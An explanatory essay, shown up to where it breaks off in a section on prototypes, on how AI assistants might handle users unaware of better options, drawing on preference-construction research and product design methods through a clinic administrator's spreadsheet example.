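# How AI assistants should serve users who cannot imagine the better option

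## The request, the missing option and the ways an assistant can respond

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs, built on large language models, that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters, explain test results, write code and fix spreadsheets. A request usually names one kind of help. Sometimes another kind would serve the person better, but they do not ask for it because they do not know it exists. Whether the assistant should then mention it is a practical problem for the companies that train these systems, and also an ethical one, because the person asked for something else.

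Suppose a clinic administrator spends two hours every Monday retyping the week's appointments from the booking system into a spreadsheet. The result has stray spaces and some surnames before first names, so she asks an assistant for a formula to tidy the appointment list she retypes every Monday. She doesn't know that the booking system has a command to export the whole list as a spreadsheet file. The retyping takes her about 90 hours over 45 working weeks, and even a good formula would not reduce that time.

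The formula is her stated request, what she literally asks the assistant to do. Her underlying goal is what she wants the request to achieve, here a clean list each Monday for less work. The export is an unanticipated alternative, an option that may serve that goal better and that she has not thought of. Her awareness set, *A*, holds the options she can bring to mind when choosing: retyping and tidying by hand, retyping and using a formula, perhaps asking a colleague to help. She picks the best of these and makes no mistake in doing so. The assistant can draw on a larger set, *B*, which holds everything in *A* and the export as well. If *V(x)* is the value of an option *x* to her, then what she loses by not knowing is

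$$L = \max_{x \in B} V(x) - \max_{x \in A} V(x)$$

Because *B* contains *A*, the loss is never negative, and it is zero when she already had the best option in mind. Suppose the exported list needs the same tidying as the typed one, and value is measured in hours saved. The best option in *A* is then to retype the list and use the formula, and the best in *B* is to export it and use the formula. *L* is the 90 hours a year of retyping, minus the few minutes it takes to learn the export. A better formula would raise the value of both options equally and leave *L* unchanged.

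The assumptions behind this do not always hold. The administrator knows things about the clinic that the assistant does not. For example, if her manager has switched off the export for privacy reasons, the option that looks best in *B* is not open to her. The formula also treats *V* as fixed before she has seen the export, though people form some preferences only while choosing.

### What a question can find out

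Suppose she had asked for a formula to fix the dates without saying whether the day or the month comes first. Her request would be ambiguous. The missing detail would be a known unknown, because the assistant could see that it needed the detail, and she could supply it by answering one question.

Such gaps are easy to find in practice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. They found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the final wording included information missing from the first, most often a limit of scope such as a period or a place (45%), then a precise technical term (37%), then a preference about the answer (33%). The sample is tiny, and selecting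 only reworded queries will produce many faulty first attempts. The technical terms are the most interesting because someone who lacks the right word is partly in the administrator's position: they cannot supply it when asked, and may have learned it from the first report.

Wen and colleagues then gave three agents test questions with such details removed. Most often the agents answered without showing any sign that they had noticed the gap. When they did notice it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Their answers covered less of what the full question called for, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a user would have received a well-sourced report that answered a slightly different question from the one they meant.

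A different problem arises when a person feels a need but cannot put it into words. The administrator may recognise a good appointment list when she sees one but be unable to state the rule that makes it good. Some researchers call this an unknown known. An assistant can help her work out the rule by asking patient questions or by giving her a couple of drafts to react to.

The export is instead an unknown unknown, something relevant that she does not know and does not know is missing. Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROPER Agents*, draw this distinction and argue that clarifying questions can address known unknowns and unknown knowns but not unknown unknowns. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, reviewed research on proactive assistants and related systems, which offer information or options nobody asked for, and rated which kinds of ignorance each type could address. Only systems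 that clarify a task in a back-and-forth with the user received even partial credit for unknown unknowns. The ratings are the three researchers' own, but their reasoning is persuasive. A system can measure its uncertainty only over the variables it already represents, so a missing variable produces no uncertainty. The administrator's case is less severe than the worst they have in mind, because the export is missing from her picture of the task but not from the assistant's.

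If the assistant asks the administrator what else she would like, she will search *A* again and request a formula that also sorts by surname, so the better option will stay hidden. Asking about her circumstances works better. She can say where the list comes from even if she has never heard of exports, and her answer lets the assistant identify the export she needs. Help-desk workers call a closely related situation the XY problem, in which someone asks about an attempted solution, X, when the real trouble is Y. The usual advice is to ask why they need X, which works because they know Y. The administrator also knows her Y, but she can't get from it to the export, so the assistant has to make that connection.

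### Why people miss options

Long experience of a program does surprisingly little to enlarge the awareness set. *The Office 12 User Interface System* (Harris, 2004), an internal Microsoft memo, reports that the then-current version of Word had about 1,500 commands. According to the company's usage data, most people used only 5 or 10 simple features and perhaps 5 more that they had read about or been shown, which is about one command in a hundred. People may know of commands they never use, so the true awareness set was probably larger, and Harris was arguing for a redesign. But later work describes a similar pattern. *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025) reports that spreadsheet users often don't adopt advanced features even after years of practice, and *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) adds that people discover new tools seldom and mostly by chance. Harris partly blamed familiarity, because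 people knew the old menus so well that they overlooked anything new in them. The administrator could have used her booking system for ten years without opening the menu that contains the export.

People also misjudge what an assistant can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, all from a free chatbot that could not browse the web, run code, open files or remember earlier sessions. In 450 of them, about 4%, they found a prompt that assumed the chatbot had one of these abilities. Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot. The method can also detect only overestimates, because people who think an assistant cannot do something don't ask for it. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and assistants have since gained many of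 these abilities, so users who learned the limits then may now underestimate what assistants can do.

Haste can also keep people from asking for the better option. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* that working out what help would be most useful takes effort, while typing a quick request takes almost none, and people tend to prefer the quick action with immediate feedback. They add that much of what people want is tacit, meaning that people know it when they see it but struggle to describe it beforehand. For example, a student who wants the problem set finished tonight may ask for the solutions, and someone who is burnt out may ask for productivity tips.

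Going back and forth with an assistant may not help if every turn refines the same request. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. Users built on earlier answers in 85.7% of them, partly because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. Users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30% of the conversations, for instance by asking it to push back on their assumptions. They were also less likely to point out missing context when Claude had produced a document, code or something else that looked finished. Anthropic cannot tell whether they were less critical or checked the work elsewhere.

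In the 1980s, Donald Norman described two gulfs that interface users face. The gulf of execution is between wanting something done and working out how to make the system do it, and the gulf of evaluation is between what the system shows and what the person understands by it. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) added the gulf of envisioning, which they think language models create. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) now lists it alongside Norman's two. Designers had mostly taken the user's intention as given. The designer of a Bold button, for example, doesn't need to know why a writer wants bold type. A blank text box offers no buttons to choose from, so the user has to arrive with an intention already formed.

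The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that foresees what the model could do with them. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing what the task should be, or how to set a goal that the model can carry out.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word it.
- The intentionality gap opens when the answer arrives. A person who has skipped the work of planning has no standard of their own to judge the output by, and cannot easily tell whether the model could do better.

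Their example is a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets a generic toast. A fuller prompt would have mentioned the retirement party, the five-minute limit and the golf. They argue that leaving out these details is often reasonable, because thinking them through is hard work and simply stating the goal tends to produce an adequate result. But people fixate on the first output and polish it, so once the administrator has a working formula, she will ask for a better formula.

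Subramonyam and colleagues offer this as a theory, and it fits the toast better than the export. The person giving the toast already knows that Taylor plays golf, but the administrator has never seen the command she needs and could not discover it by envisioning. The theory does explain why she asks for a formula instead of describing her Monday.

More recent evidence suggests that people are putting less into their prompts. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that set a task, the share that left the action unstated, such as a pasted essay with no instruction, rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Some of these prompts were follow-ups like "try again", but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%. The prompts come from conversations users chose to share publicly, and the population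 of users changed a great deal between the two years, so the figures don't show that individual users became terser. Šekrst and Karlić read the trend as growing trust in the system's power to infer what users mean. Even if they are right, users who trust an assistant to infer an unstated action may not expect it to find a missing option, and a shorter message gives it fewer clues to find one with. The only hint of the export in the administrator's request is her passing mention of retyping, which a terser user would have left out.

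### Five responses

Faced with her message, an assistant can do one of five things.

1. Do as asked. It writes the formula. She has what she wanted at once and goes on retyping.
2. Do it and mention the alternative. The formula comes first, and after it a sentence saying that many booking systems can export such a list, which would end the retyping. If hers cannot, she has lost a few seconds.
3. Ask first. Before writing anything, it asks where the list comes from. She has to wait for her formula, and the question may seem beside the point, but the assistant avoids recommending an export to someone who copies her list from a paper diary.
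4. Show several options. It sets out the formula, the export and perhaps a weekly report that the booking system sends by email. She now has to compare them, and the order and wording of the list may sway her.
5. Do the alternative instead. It gives her instructions for the export and no formula or, if it has access to the booking system, runs the export itself. When the guess is right she saves the most time for the least effort. When the clinic has disabled the export, she is left on a Monday morning with an untidy list and no formula.

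If the assistant does as asked, her awareness set *A* stays the same. Mentioning the export, or listing it among other options, moves it from *B* into *A* and leaves the choice with her. A well-aimed question can do the same. If the assistant does the alternative instead, it bypasses *A* and chooses from *B* on her behalf, using its own estimate of what each option is worth to her.

Jo and colleagues propose a similar set of actions for a system to choose among: widen the range of help on offer, ask for missing information, help the user form an intention, or generate the answer. In their account, the system generates the answer once the request is clear enough, which leaves little room for also mentioning an alternative in the same reply. The administrator's request is already clear, so an assistant that checked only for clarity would write the formula without mentioning an alternative.

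The response she gets depends heavily on how the developer trained the assistant. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text, and usually teaches it to answer requests in two stages. In the first, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model is trained to imitate them. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two or more answers to the same request and people pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which response people will prefer, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Some variants skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Jo and colleagues argue that this kind of training assumes the user's intention is settled before the conversation starts, and that this assumption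 is partly responsible for the failures they call "Fantasia interactions". The same procedure can still teach an assistant to mention an export. If the sample answers mention useful alternatives, the model learns to do so, and if raters prefer such answers, RLHF makes the model more likely to give them.

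## How people form a preference for something they have not seen

Under the loss *L* in the previous section, the export had a value to the administrator before she had heard of it. But she has never accepted or refused an export. If someone asked her today how much she would like one, she would have to work out an answer on the spot, and her answer might depend on how they asked.

Economists have usually assumed that telling a person about an option does not change what she wants. In the standard theory of choice, she has a complete ranking of the options, and her choices reveal it. On this view, an assistant that tells an administrator about an export she did not know about only lets her act on a preference she already has. From the late 1960s, psychologists collected evidence that people often have constructed preferences instead, which they form while choosing or answering, and that the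 way a choice is presented helps shape these preferences. Critics replied that people also have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like or dislike something, present before they encounter it. If the administrator has an inherent preference for the export, the assistant gives her something she was already disposed to want, but if she has to construct one, the assistant's wording becomes part of the reason she wants it.

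### Choosing and pricing

Procedure invariance is the requirement that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on how they are asked, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale should show the same stone to be heavier. For example, someone who picks one option over another should also put a higher price on it.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews a long series of experiments in which people did not. In the best known, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered bets to people on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents. One pair was:

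- the P bet, with an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- the $ bet, with a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

The two bets have the same average return, in chips:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12)-\tfrac{1}{12}(24)=9 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{2}{12}(79)-\tfrac{10}{12}(5)=9$$

The P bet is safer than the $ bet. Each person first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but people asked more for the $ bet about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% asked more for the $ bet.

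Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but values it at 10 chips and the $ bet at 15. A dealer sells her the $ bet for 15 chips, takes it back in exchange for the P bet, which she prefers, and then buys the P bet from her for 10. She is five chips poorer, holds neither bet, and will accept the same deals again. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants persisted in the pattern.

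The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments. They listed thirteen objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. Their own experiments, published in 1979, controlled for these objections, and the preference reversals remained.

Slovic explains the reversals by arguing that choosing and pricing draw attention to different things. People who choose between bets look mainly at the chance of winning. People who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. Because a price is a sum of money, the sums of money in the bet weigh more heavily. When the experimenters replaced the cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

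That leaves open whether people have a consistent ranking at all. A reversal could mean that someone's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing each give a consistent ranking, but different ones. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished between these explanations by adding a sure sum of cash that fell between a person's two prices. For the woman with prices of 10 and 15, it might be 12 chips. She prefers the P bet to the $ bet, so if she also takes the $ bet over the 12 chips and the 12 chips over the P bet, her choices go in a circle. If she takes the 12 chips over the $ bet, she overpriced the $ bet at 15. If she takes the P bet over the 12 chips, she underpriced the P bet at 10.

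Only about 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that the preference changed with the method used to elicit it. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. Most people's choices were therefore consistent with one another but not with their prices. This does not show that choosing reveals the true preference and pricing distorts it, because "overpriced" only means that the price was too high to agree with the choice.

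Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994 later eliminated the reversals. They used markets in which people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. A person who hears of an option for the first time has had none of this practice. Slovic limits the argument to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, where people have no "master list" of preferences to read from. Whether to use an export command is not a very important choice, but it is unfamiliar to someone who has never seen one.

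### Arbitrary amounts in a sensible order

Few people have strong views on casino bets, so similar results with ordinary goods are more troubling. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they wrote down the most they would pay for each. A random draw could turn either answer into a real sale.

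Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students, whatever their number, valued the keyboard more than a trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which the amounts are arbitrary but coherent with one another.

The students may have taken the number as a hint because they didn't know what keyboards cost. Ariely and colleagues therefore tested something that had no market price and that people could sample in full, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. First, 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard 30 seconds of it. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and asked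 the rest neither question. In each of the next nine trials, people named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. Those who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The gap did not close over the nine trials. But people wanted more for longer noises, on average 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 and 66 for 60.

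Auctions did not remove the effect of the starting figure either. When groups of six to eight students bid against one another to hear the noise for pay, bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that had started from $1 stayed well above those that had started from 10 cents. This seems to conflict with the markets that removed preference reversals. The results probably differ because those markets penalized people for contradicting themselves, whereas a bidder who starts from an arbitrary high figure can keep her bids consistently high without contradicting herself.

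Ariely and colleagues think that a person's first answer becomes a precedent for later ones, which they call imprinting. To test this, they played 44 people three equally unpleasant sounds. Half considered 10 cents for the first sound, 50 for the second and 90 for the last, and the other half considered the same amounts in reverse order. By the last sound, everyone had seen all three amounts, but people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45. The first amount therefore affected their answers more than the most recent one.

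In another of the experiments, however, the starting figure made no detectable difference when 90 students ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The students found the noise about equally unpleasant, but they lacked a way to convert that unpleasantness into money. The administrator may be in a similar position. She can readily say that less retyping is better, but she may have only a vague idea how many minutes of searching through menus the export is worth.

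### What experience settles

A first-time parent shopping for a pushchair may notice that some are heavy and some are light without knowing which to want. A heavy one might be steadier, and a light one easier to steer. A parent who has already pushed a heavy one for two years usually knows which they prefer. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, use this example to argue that the psychologists are right about newcomers, who construct their preferences, and the economists are right about people with experience, which gradually makes preferences stable.

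Hoeffler and Ariely also tested which kinds of experience make preferences stable. In their first study, 84 students evaluated unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which counted towards the students' pay. The students first had 20 practice trials. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another read the descriptions and heard the sounds. A third group chose between pairs in which one sound was clearly better, while a fourth had to make harder choices, such as weighing a louder noise against more points. Everyone then made 45 choices among new sounds and divided 100 points among those sounds to show how much they liked each. The researchers counted how often the choices contradicted these ratings.

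Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard trade-offs stabilised preferences fastest, but their evidence is mixed. In their planned comparisons, the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between groups. But over the 45 choices, contradictions fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, which would make sense if those students had settled their preferences earlier. The result for confidence is clearer. Students who had started with easy choices were much surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones, though their choices were no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that these students mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own tastes.

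In a second study, of 182 students, those who chose once between two products were slightly more certain how much each feature mattered than those who had only read about the products, but the difference was marginal. In the third, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their picks went against their later ratings 60% of the time in the first six choices and 49% of the time in the last six. Random picks would have gone against the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began only a little better than chance.

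Hoeffler and Ariely add that experience can change what a person likes. Many people find their first beer disgusting, move on to sweet, light beers and end up preferring bitter ones. Their early dislike was clear to them, but it was a poor predictor of what they would drink five years later.

### How long a constructed preference lasts

If the administrator talks herself into liking the export while she is choosing, she may no longer like it next Monday. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested how quickly such changes wear off. They asked 28 undergraduates to imagine they were about to leave college and to rate job features, such as a cubicle or a 35-minute commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two offers. One paid $800 above the industry average and gave more holiday, and the other paid $600 below it but came with a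 private office and an 18-minute commute.

Right after choosing, the students rated the features again. They liked the good points of their chosen job more than before and minded its bad points less, and the reverse was true for the job they had rejected. A combined score of how far the ratings favoured the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it. A week later it was 0.10, which was not significantly different from the starting level.

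In a second experiment, 82 students made that choice and then another between two new jobs. The change wore off within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. It persisted among those who had first chosen the better-paid job, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. In both experiments, before the students knew the offers, their ratings already leaned towards the job they later chose. Choosing strengthened that preference and did not reverse it.

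The jobs in these experiments were hypothetical, and participants already understood features such as the commute. Simon and colleagues expect effects to last longer when the features are new to people, as they are for the administrator. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, describe research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases months later by about a third. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes mixed results on whether such effects last, with some reports of preferences enduring for years. A warm reaction to a new option might therefore fade within a quarter of an hour or develop into a habit.

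Weber and Johnson also think that people form preferences by putting a series of questions to their memory, usually without noticing, and that answering the early questions makes it harder to recall material for the later ones. Someone selling her house thinks first of its good features, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks. For an option they have never seen, people can recall only things that resemble it. If the administrator hears "export" and remembers the software update that lost a morning's bookings, she may say no for that reason.

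### Whether the preference was there all along

Itamar Simonson had studied constructed preferences for years when he argued, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007), that the field had overstated them. He accepts that construction often matters, but says much of the evidence for it shows only that people are bad at judging absolute amounts and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Some of the best-known demonstrations also used unusual tasks. The students who put a price on hearing a scream, for example, had no reason to have thought about the question before.

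Simonson argues that people are receptive or unreceptive to certain things regardless of context, including things that "may not yet exist". These inherent preferences matter most when people experience the object, because fewer reference points then influence their judgment. The pillow in the paper's title was Simonson's own. He had been satisfied with how he slept before he tried it, and then it delighted him. If Simonson is right, the administrator could be content with her Mondays and still have a preference that the export would satisfy.

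It is hard to see what evidence would count against Simonson's claim that people have inherent preferences for things they have not yet tried. If a user likes a new option, one can say she had a dormant preference for it, and if she doesn't, that she had none. Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, call the idea of inherent preferences unclear. They argue that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that researchers would do better to study the conditions under which preferences become stable. They add that construction can influence how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This is a serious problem for Simonson, who relies on experience to reveal preferences that already existed. If the way an option is presented also affects how much people enjoy it, trying it is not a neutral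 test. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

*The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) keeps a more modest version of Simonson's idea. It proposes that people have dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort, speed or pleasure, which become preferences for particular products when people encounter them. Nobody could have preferred the motion-sensing remote of the Nintendo Wii games console before encountering it, but someone could have had a strong disposition towards lifelike games. A child who has never eaten chocolate can have a disposition towards sweet food and so prefer chocolate to broccoli the first time she tastes both.

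This version is easier to use because people can show a disposition towards a broad quality before the new option arrives. The administrator may complain about repetitive work or use every keyboard shortcut she knows. Either would be some evidence that she will like the export, though she has no view on exports yet. Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to test whether a disposition or the setting drove a particular choice; the shop might have influenced Simonson's liking for the pillow, for example.

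### Disposition and context in one formula

To put both influences together, Kivetz and colleagues start from a formula that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

$$V(x,S) = v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S)$$

Here *x* is the option a person is judging and *S* is the set of options in front of her. The other terms are:

- *v(x)*, the value she would put on *x* whatever else was on offer
- *g(x,S)*, the amount that *x* gains or loses from the other options in *S*
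- *θ*, the weight that this context carries with her
- *V(x,S)*, the resulting value, which decides what she chooses

If *θ* is zero, context has no effect and she behaves as the standard theory predicts. The *V(x)* in the previous section was this special case.

A receptionist at a smaller clinic might also ask for a tidying formula, but her list takes only ten minutes to retype, so learning to use the export would save her little. Suppose the formula is worth 6 to her and the export 5. If an assistant offers only these two, neither is the moderate choice, so *g* is zero for both and she takes the formula.

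The assistant now adds another option, a program that copies the bookings into a spreadsheet every night and takes an afternoon to set up. The program is worth only 2 to her. But the export now falls between an option that takes very little effort and one that takes a lot, and people tend to favour the middle option in a set, which researchers call the compromise effect. Let *g* be 2 for the middle option and 0 for the others, and let *θ* be 0.75.

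| Option | *v(x)* | *V* with two options | *V* with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Export | 5 | 5 | 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 |
| Nightly program | 2 | not offered | 2 |

She now picks the export, though she has learned nothing new about it or the formula and has no interest in the program that changed her mind. Measured by *v*, she is one point worse off. In this example the choice flips only if *θ* is above 0.5, so a receptionist with a *θ* of 0.25 would put the export at 5.5 and still pick the formula. An assistant that lists options is choosing *S*, so it can sway her even if everything it tells her is true.

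The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that construction matters most when two options are close, because even a small context effect can then reverse the preference. For the administrator with two hours of typing every Monday, the export might be worth 20 and the formula 6, and only a very large context effect would reverse that.

Kivetz and colleagues treat the formula as a starting point. They expect *θ* to differ between people, kinds of product and settings. Context might also distort *v* rather than add to it, as in some of their own models, and a formula can fit people's choices well without describing what happens in their heads. The value *v* can also shift slowly as people learn or tire of things, and a choice that context produced today may influence what a person likes later. That last possibility makes it hard to say whether *v* or *V* represents a person's true interest.

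### Three users with the same request

Suppose three people each ask an assistant for a formula to tidy a retyped list, and none of them has heard of the export.

Maya has a dormant disposition to like the export, because she resents repetitive work and has found a shortcut for almost everything else she does. Whether Ruth, the receptionist with the ten-minute list, likes the export will depend on how the assistant presents it. Joan has a settled preference against the export, although she has never seen it. She retypes the list because she catches double bookings by reading every name, and she dislikes anything that would do the reading for her.

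Their first reactions don't reliably show what they would prefer. Maya might refuse because the word reminds her of a bad software update. Ruth might accept because the export was the middle item of three, and Joan might say it sounds useful out of politeness. How sure they sound doesn't help much either, since the most confident students in Hoeffler and Ariely's study were those who had started with easy choices.

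A researcher could learn more by changing the presentation, such as by mentioning the export first or last, offering it with and without the nightly program, or asking for a choice on one occasion and a rating on another. Ruth's answers should change with the presentation, while Maya's and Joan's should mostly stay the same. But the researcher can't ask Ruth the same question ten times as if it were new, because she will remember her earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. Showing different versions to different people avoids this problem, but it only measures how much presentation matters on average and doesn't identify the people like Ruth, whose answers depend on it. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that statistical models might estimate *θ* for individuals even from sparse data.

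A trial can show how Maya and Joan differ. If each uses the export for several Mondays and is then free to choose, Maya will probably keep it and Joan will go back to typing. The trial should last longer than the week in which Simon and colleagues saw inflated ratings subside, and long enough for the menu to become familiar. What the two women do afterwards, unprompted, is better evidence than another rating, since Weber and Johnson's examples suggest that asking people about a preference can change it. Bettman and colleagues' objection still applies, because the way someone introduced the export could affect what Maya thinks of it.

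Joan's preference is the easiest to discover beforehand. An assistant could ask what she uses the typing for before it mentions any alternative. If she says it is how she checks for double bookings, the assistant's description of the export cannot have shaped that reason.

Ruth and Maya are the hardest to tell apart, because a constructed preference can look stable while the context stays the same. If the assistant shows Ruth the same three options every Monday, she may pick the export every time. To find out whether she is like Maya, someone would have to take the nightly program off the list.

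## How product designers find needs that people cannot state

Product designers often have to guess what people will like before anyone has tried it. Many of them quote a remark that Henry Ford probably never made, that if he had asked people what they wanted, "they would have said faster horses". Staff at The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, have spent years checking sayings attributed to him. According to their page *Henry Ford's Quotations* (2013), nobody has satisfactorily traced this one to Ford, and it began to appear only in the early 21st century.

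The faster-horse line is partly right. The administrator who asked for a formula was asking for a faster horse. In *The Henry Ford Fallacy*, Verraes (2014) accepts that users who are asked what they want will suggest additions to what they already have, and that they seldom ask for a rethink and never ask for a feature to be removed. But Verraes complains that people mostly quote the line as an excuse for ignoring users. If Ford had kept asking people what problem they had, they would have told him that they wanted to get places faster, more cheaply, more comfortably and with less fuss. The design consultant Gareth Dunlop also argues that customers can explain the problem and that finding the solution is the designer's job. Dunlop adds that Ford's intuition eventually failed him. General Motors studied its customers, and Ford's share of the market fell from two-thirds in 1921 to one-third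 five years later.

The administrator can describe her Monday, but she won't describe an export, just as Verraes's travellers would not have described a car. Designers have several ways to work from her account of the day to something she hasn't thought of.

### Watching people work

In *Seeing Is Believing*, Leonard and Rayport (1997) describe techniques they call empathic design, in which designers look for needs by watching people in their homes and workplaces. In one example, a woman told interviewers that she had no complaints about her editing software. When she used it in front of an observer, she realised that the text did not wrap around pictures and that this kept disrupting her work. She was so used to working around the problem that she had never mentioned it.

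At the clinic, the designers would first decide whom to watch and who should watch. Leonard and Rayport recommend a small team of people with different training, including someone experienced in observing behaviour and someone who knows what the company can build. The team would film the administrator's Monday morning and ask her very little, perhaps only why she was doing something. Afterwards they would review the film with colleagues who had not been there, list every problem they saw, brainstorm solutions and build rough prototypes of the best ones.

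The film would show her copying names from the booking system in one window to a spreadsheet in the other. Anyone who knew the booking system well would think of the export within minutes. Someone who didn't might design a better spreadsheet instead, which is why the team needs a member with technical knowledge. The film could also keep the team from suggesting the export to Joan, who retypes her list to catch double bookings. They would see her stop at a name, scroll back and pick up the phone.

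Watching is most useful for problems that people don't regard as problems. A product developer from Hewlett-Packard observed a surgeon who followed the operation on a television screen. Nurses kept blocking the view for a few seconds as they walked past, and no one complained. The developer began to think about a lightweight helmet that would hold the picture in front of the surgeon's eyes. The administrator likewise mentions her retyping without complaint.

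Leonard and Rayport treat observation as a supplement to ordinary market research, because it produces ideas that a company still has to test. They say asking customers works well when they already know something similar. Customers could judge peel-off stamps, for example, because they had used peel-off labels.

### Asking about the job

An interviewer can learn some of the same things without a visit. *Giving Customers a Fair Hearing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises a study of 10,000 statements of customer needs from many industries. It reports that companies had no settled definition of a need and too often asked customers to react to possible solutions. It recommends asking instead what job a customer is trying to get done and which steps go badly, because customers are experts on those. A good answer identifies what should improve, such as the speed of the job or the consistency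 of the results.

The administrator's job is to give the clinic an accurate list of the week's appointments every Monday. She probably wants to spend less time on it and get fewer names wrong. Neither outcome refers to typing or formulas, so a designer can compare the export and the formula by how well each achieves both outcomes. The formula would shorten the tidying, while the export would remove the typing and the errors it causes.

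People don't always answer at this level, so interviewers use questions that lead them there. Dunlop mentions the "five whys", in which the interviewer keeps asking for the cause behind each answer, and a question that assumes the request has been granted, such as what a faster horse would let you do. An interviewer could ask the administrator what a perfect formula would let her do. She might start to say that she could finish the list before the phones start at nine, then realise that the typing alone takes longer than that.

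Designers can also ask people to compare things they already know. *Creating Breakthrough Products from Hidden Needs* (Goffin, 2011) recommends repertory grid analysis, a technique from psychology that uses such comparisons to find out how people think about products. If an interviewer asked the administrator how the appointment list differed from the other lists she handles, she might say that the payroll list arrives as a file and she never has to type it.

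Designers can also learn about the administrator's needs from other people. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of lead users. Goffin defines them as customers who use a product in far more demanding conditions than most people do. They often have to modify the product, and designers can adapt their modifications for everyone else. The manufacturer 3M studied field hospitals in combat zones to learn how to make better hygiene products for operating rooms. The administrator's lead user might be a scheduler at a large hospital with 3,000 appointments a week. Nobody can retype that many, so the scheduler will have found the export years ago or persuaded someone to build one. An assistant can't interview that scheduler, but the text it learned from may well include forum posts by similar people.

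Much of the evidence for these methods comes from success stories told by people who teach them. Leonard and Rayport describe how visits to customers' homes led to Huggies Pull-Ups, which reached annual sales of $400 million before competitors caught on. Goffin describes a Bosch factory that used three methods together before it successfully entered a crowded market for pharmaceutical packaging machines. Neither account includes a count of the visits and interviews that produced nothing useful. Postma, Zwartkruis-Pelgrim and colleagues, in *Challenges of Doing Empathic Design*, tried empathic design in several projects at Philips Research and report some success, along with eight challenges.

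### One prototype or three

The evidence is better on what happens when designers show people a prototype. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, suspected that people who see only one design are too polite about it. They drew three versions of a touch-screen heating control on index cards, all with the same functions. One used round dials and clock faces, one used drop-down lists, and one used timelines with sliders.

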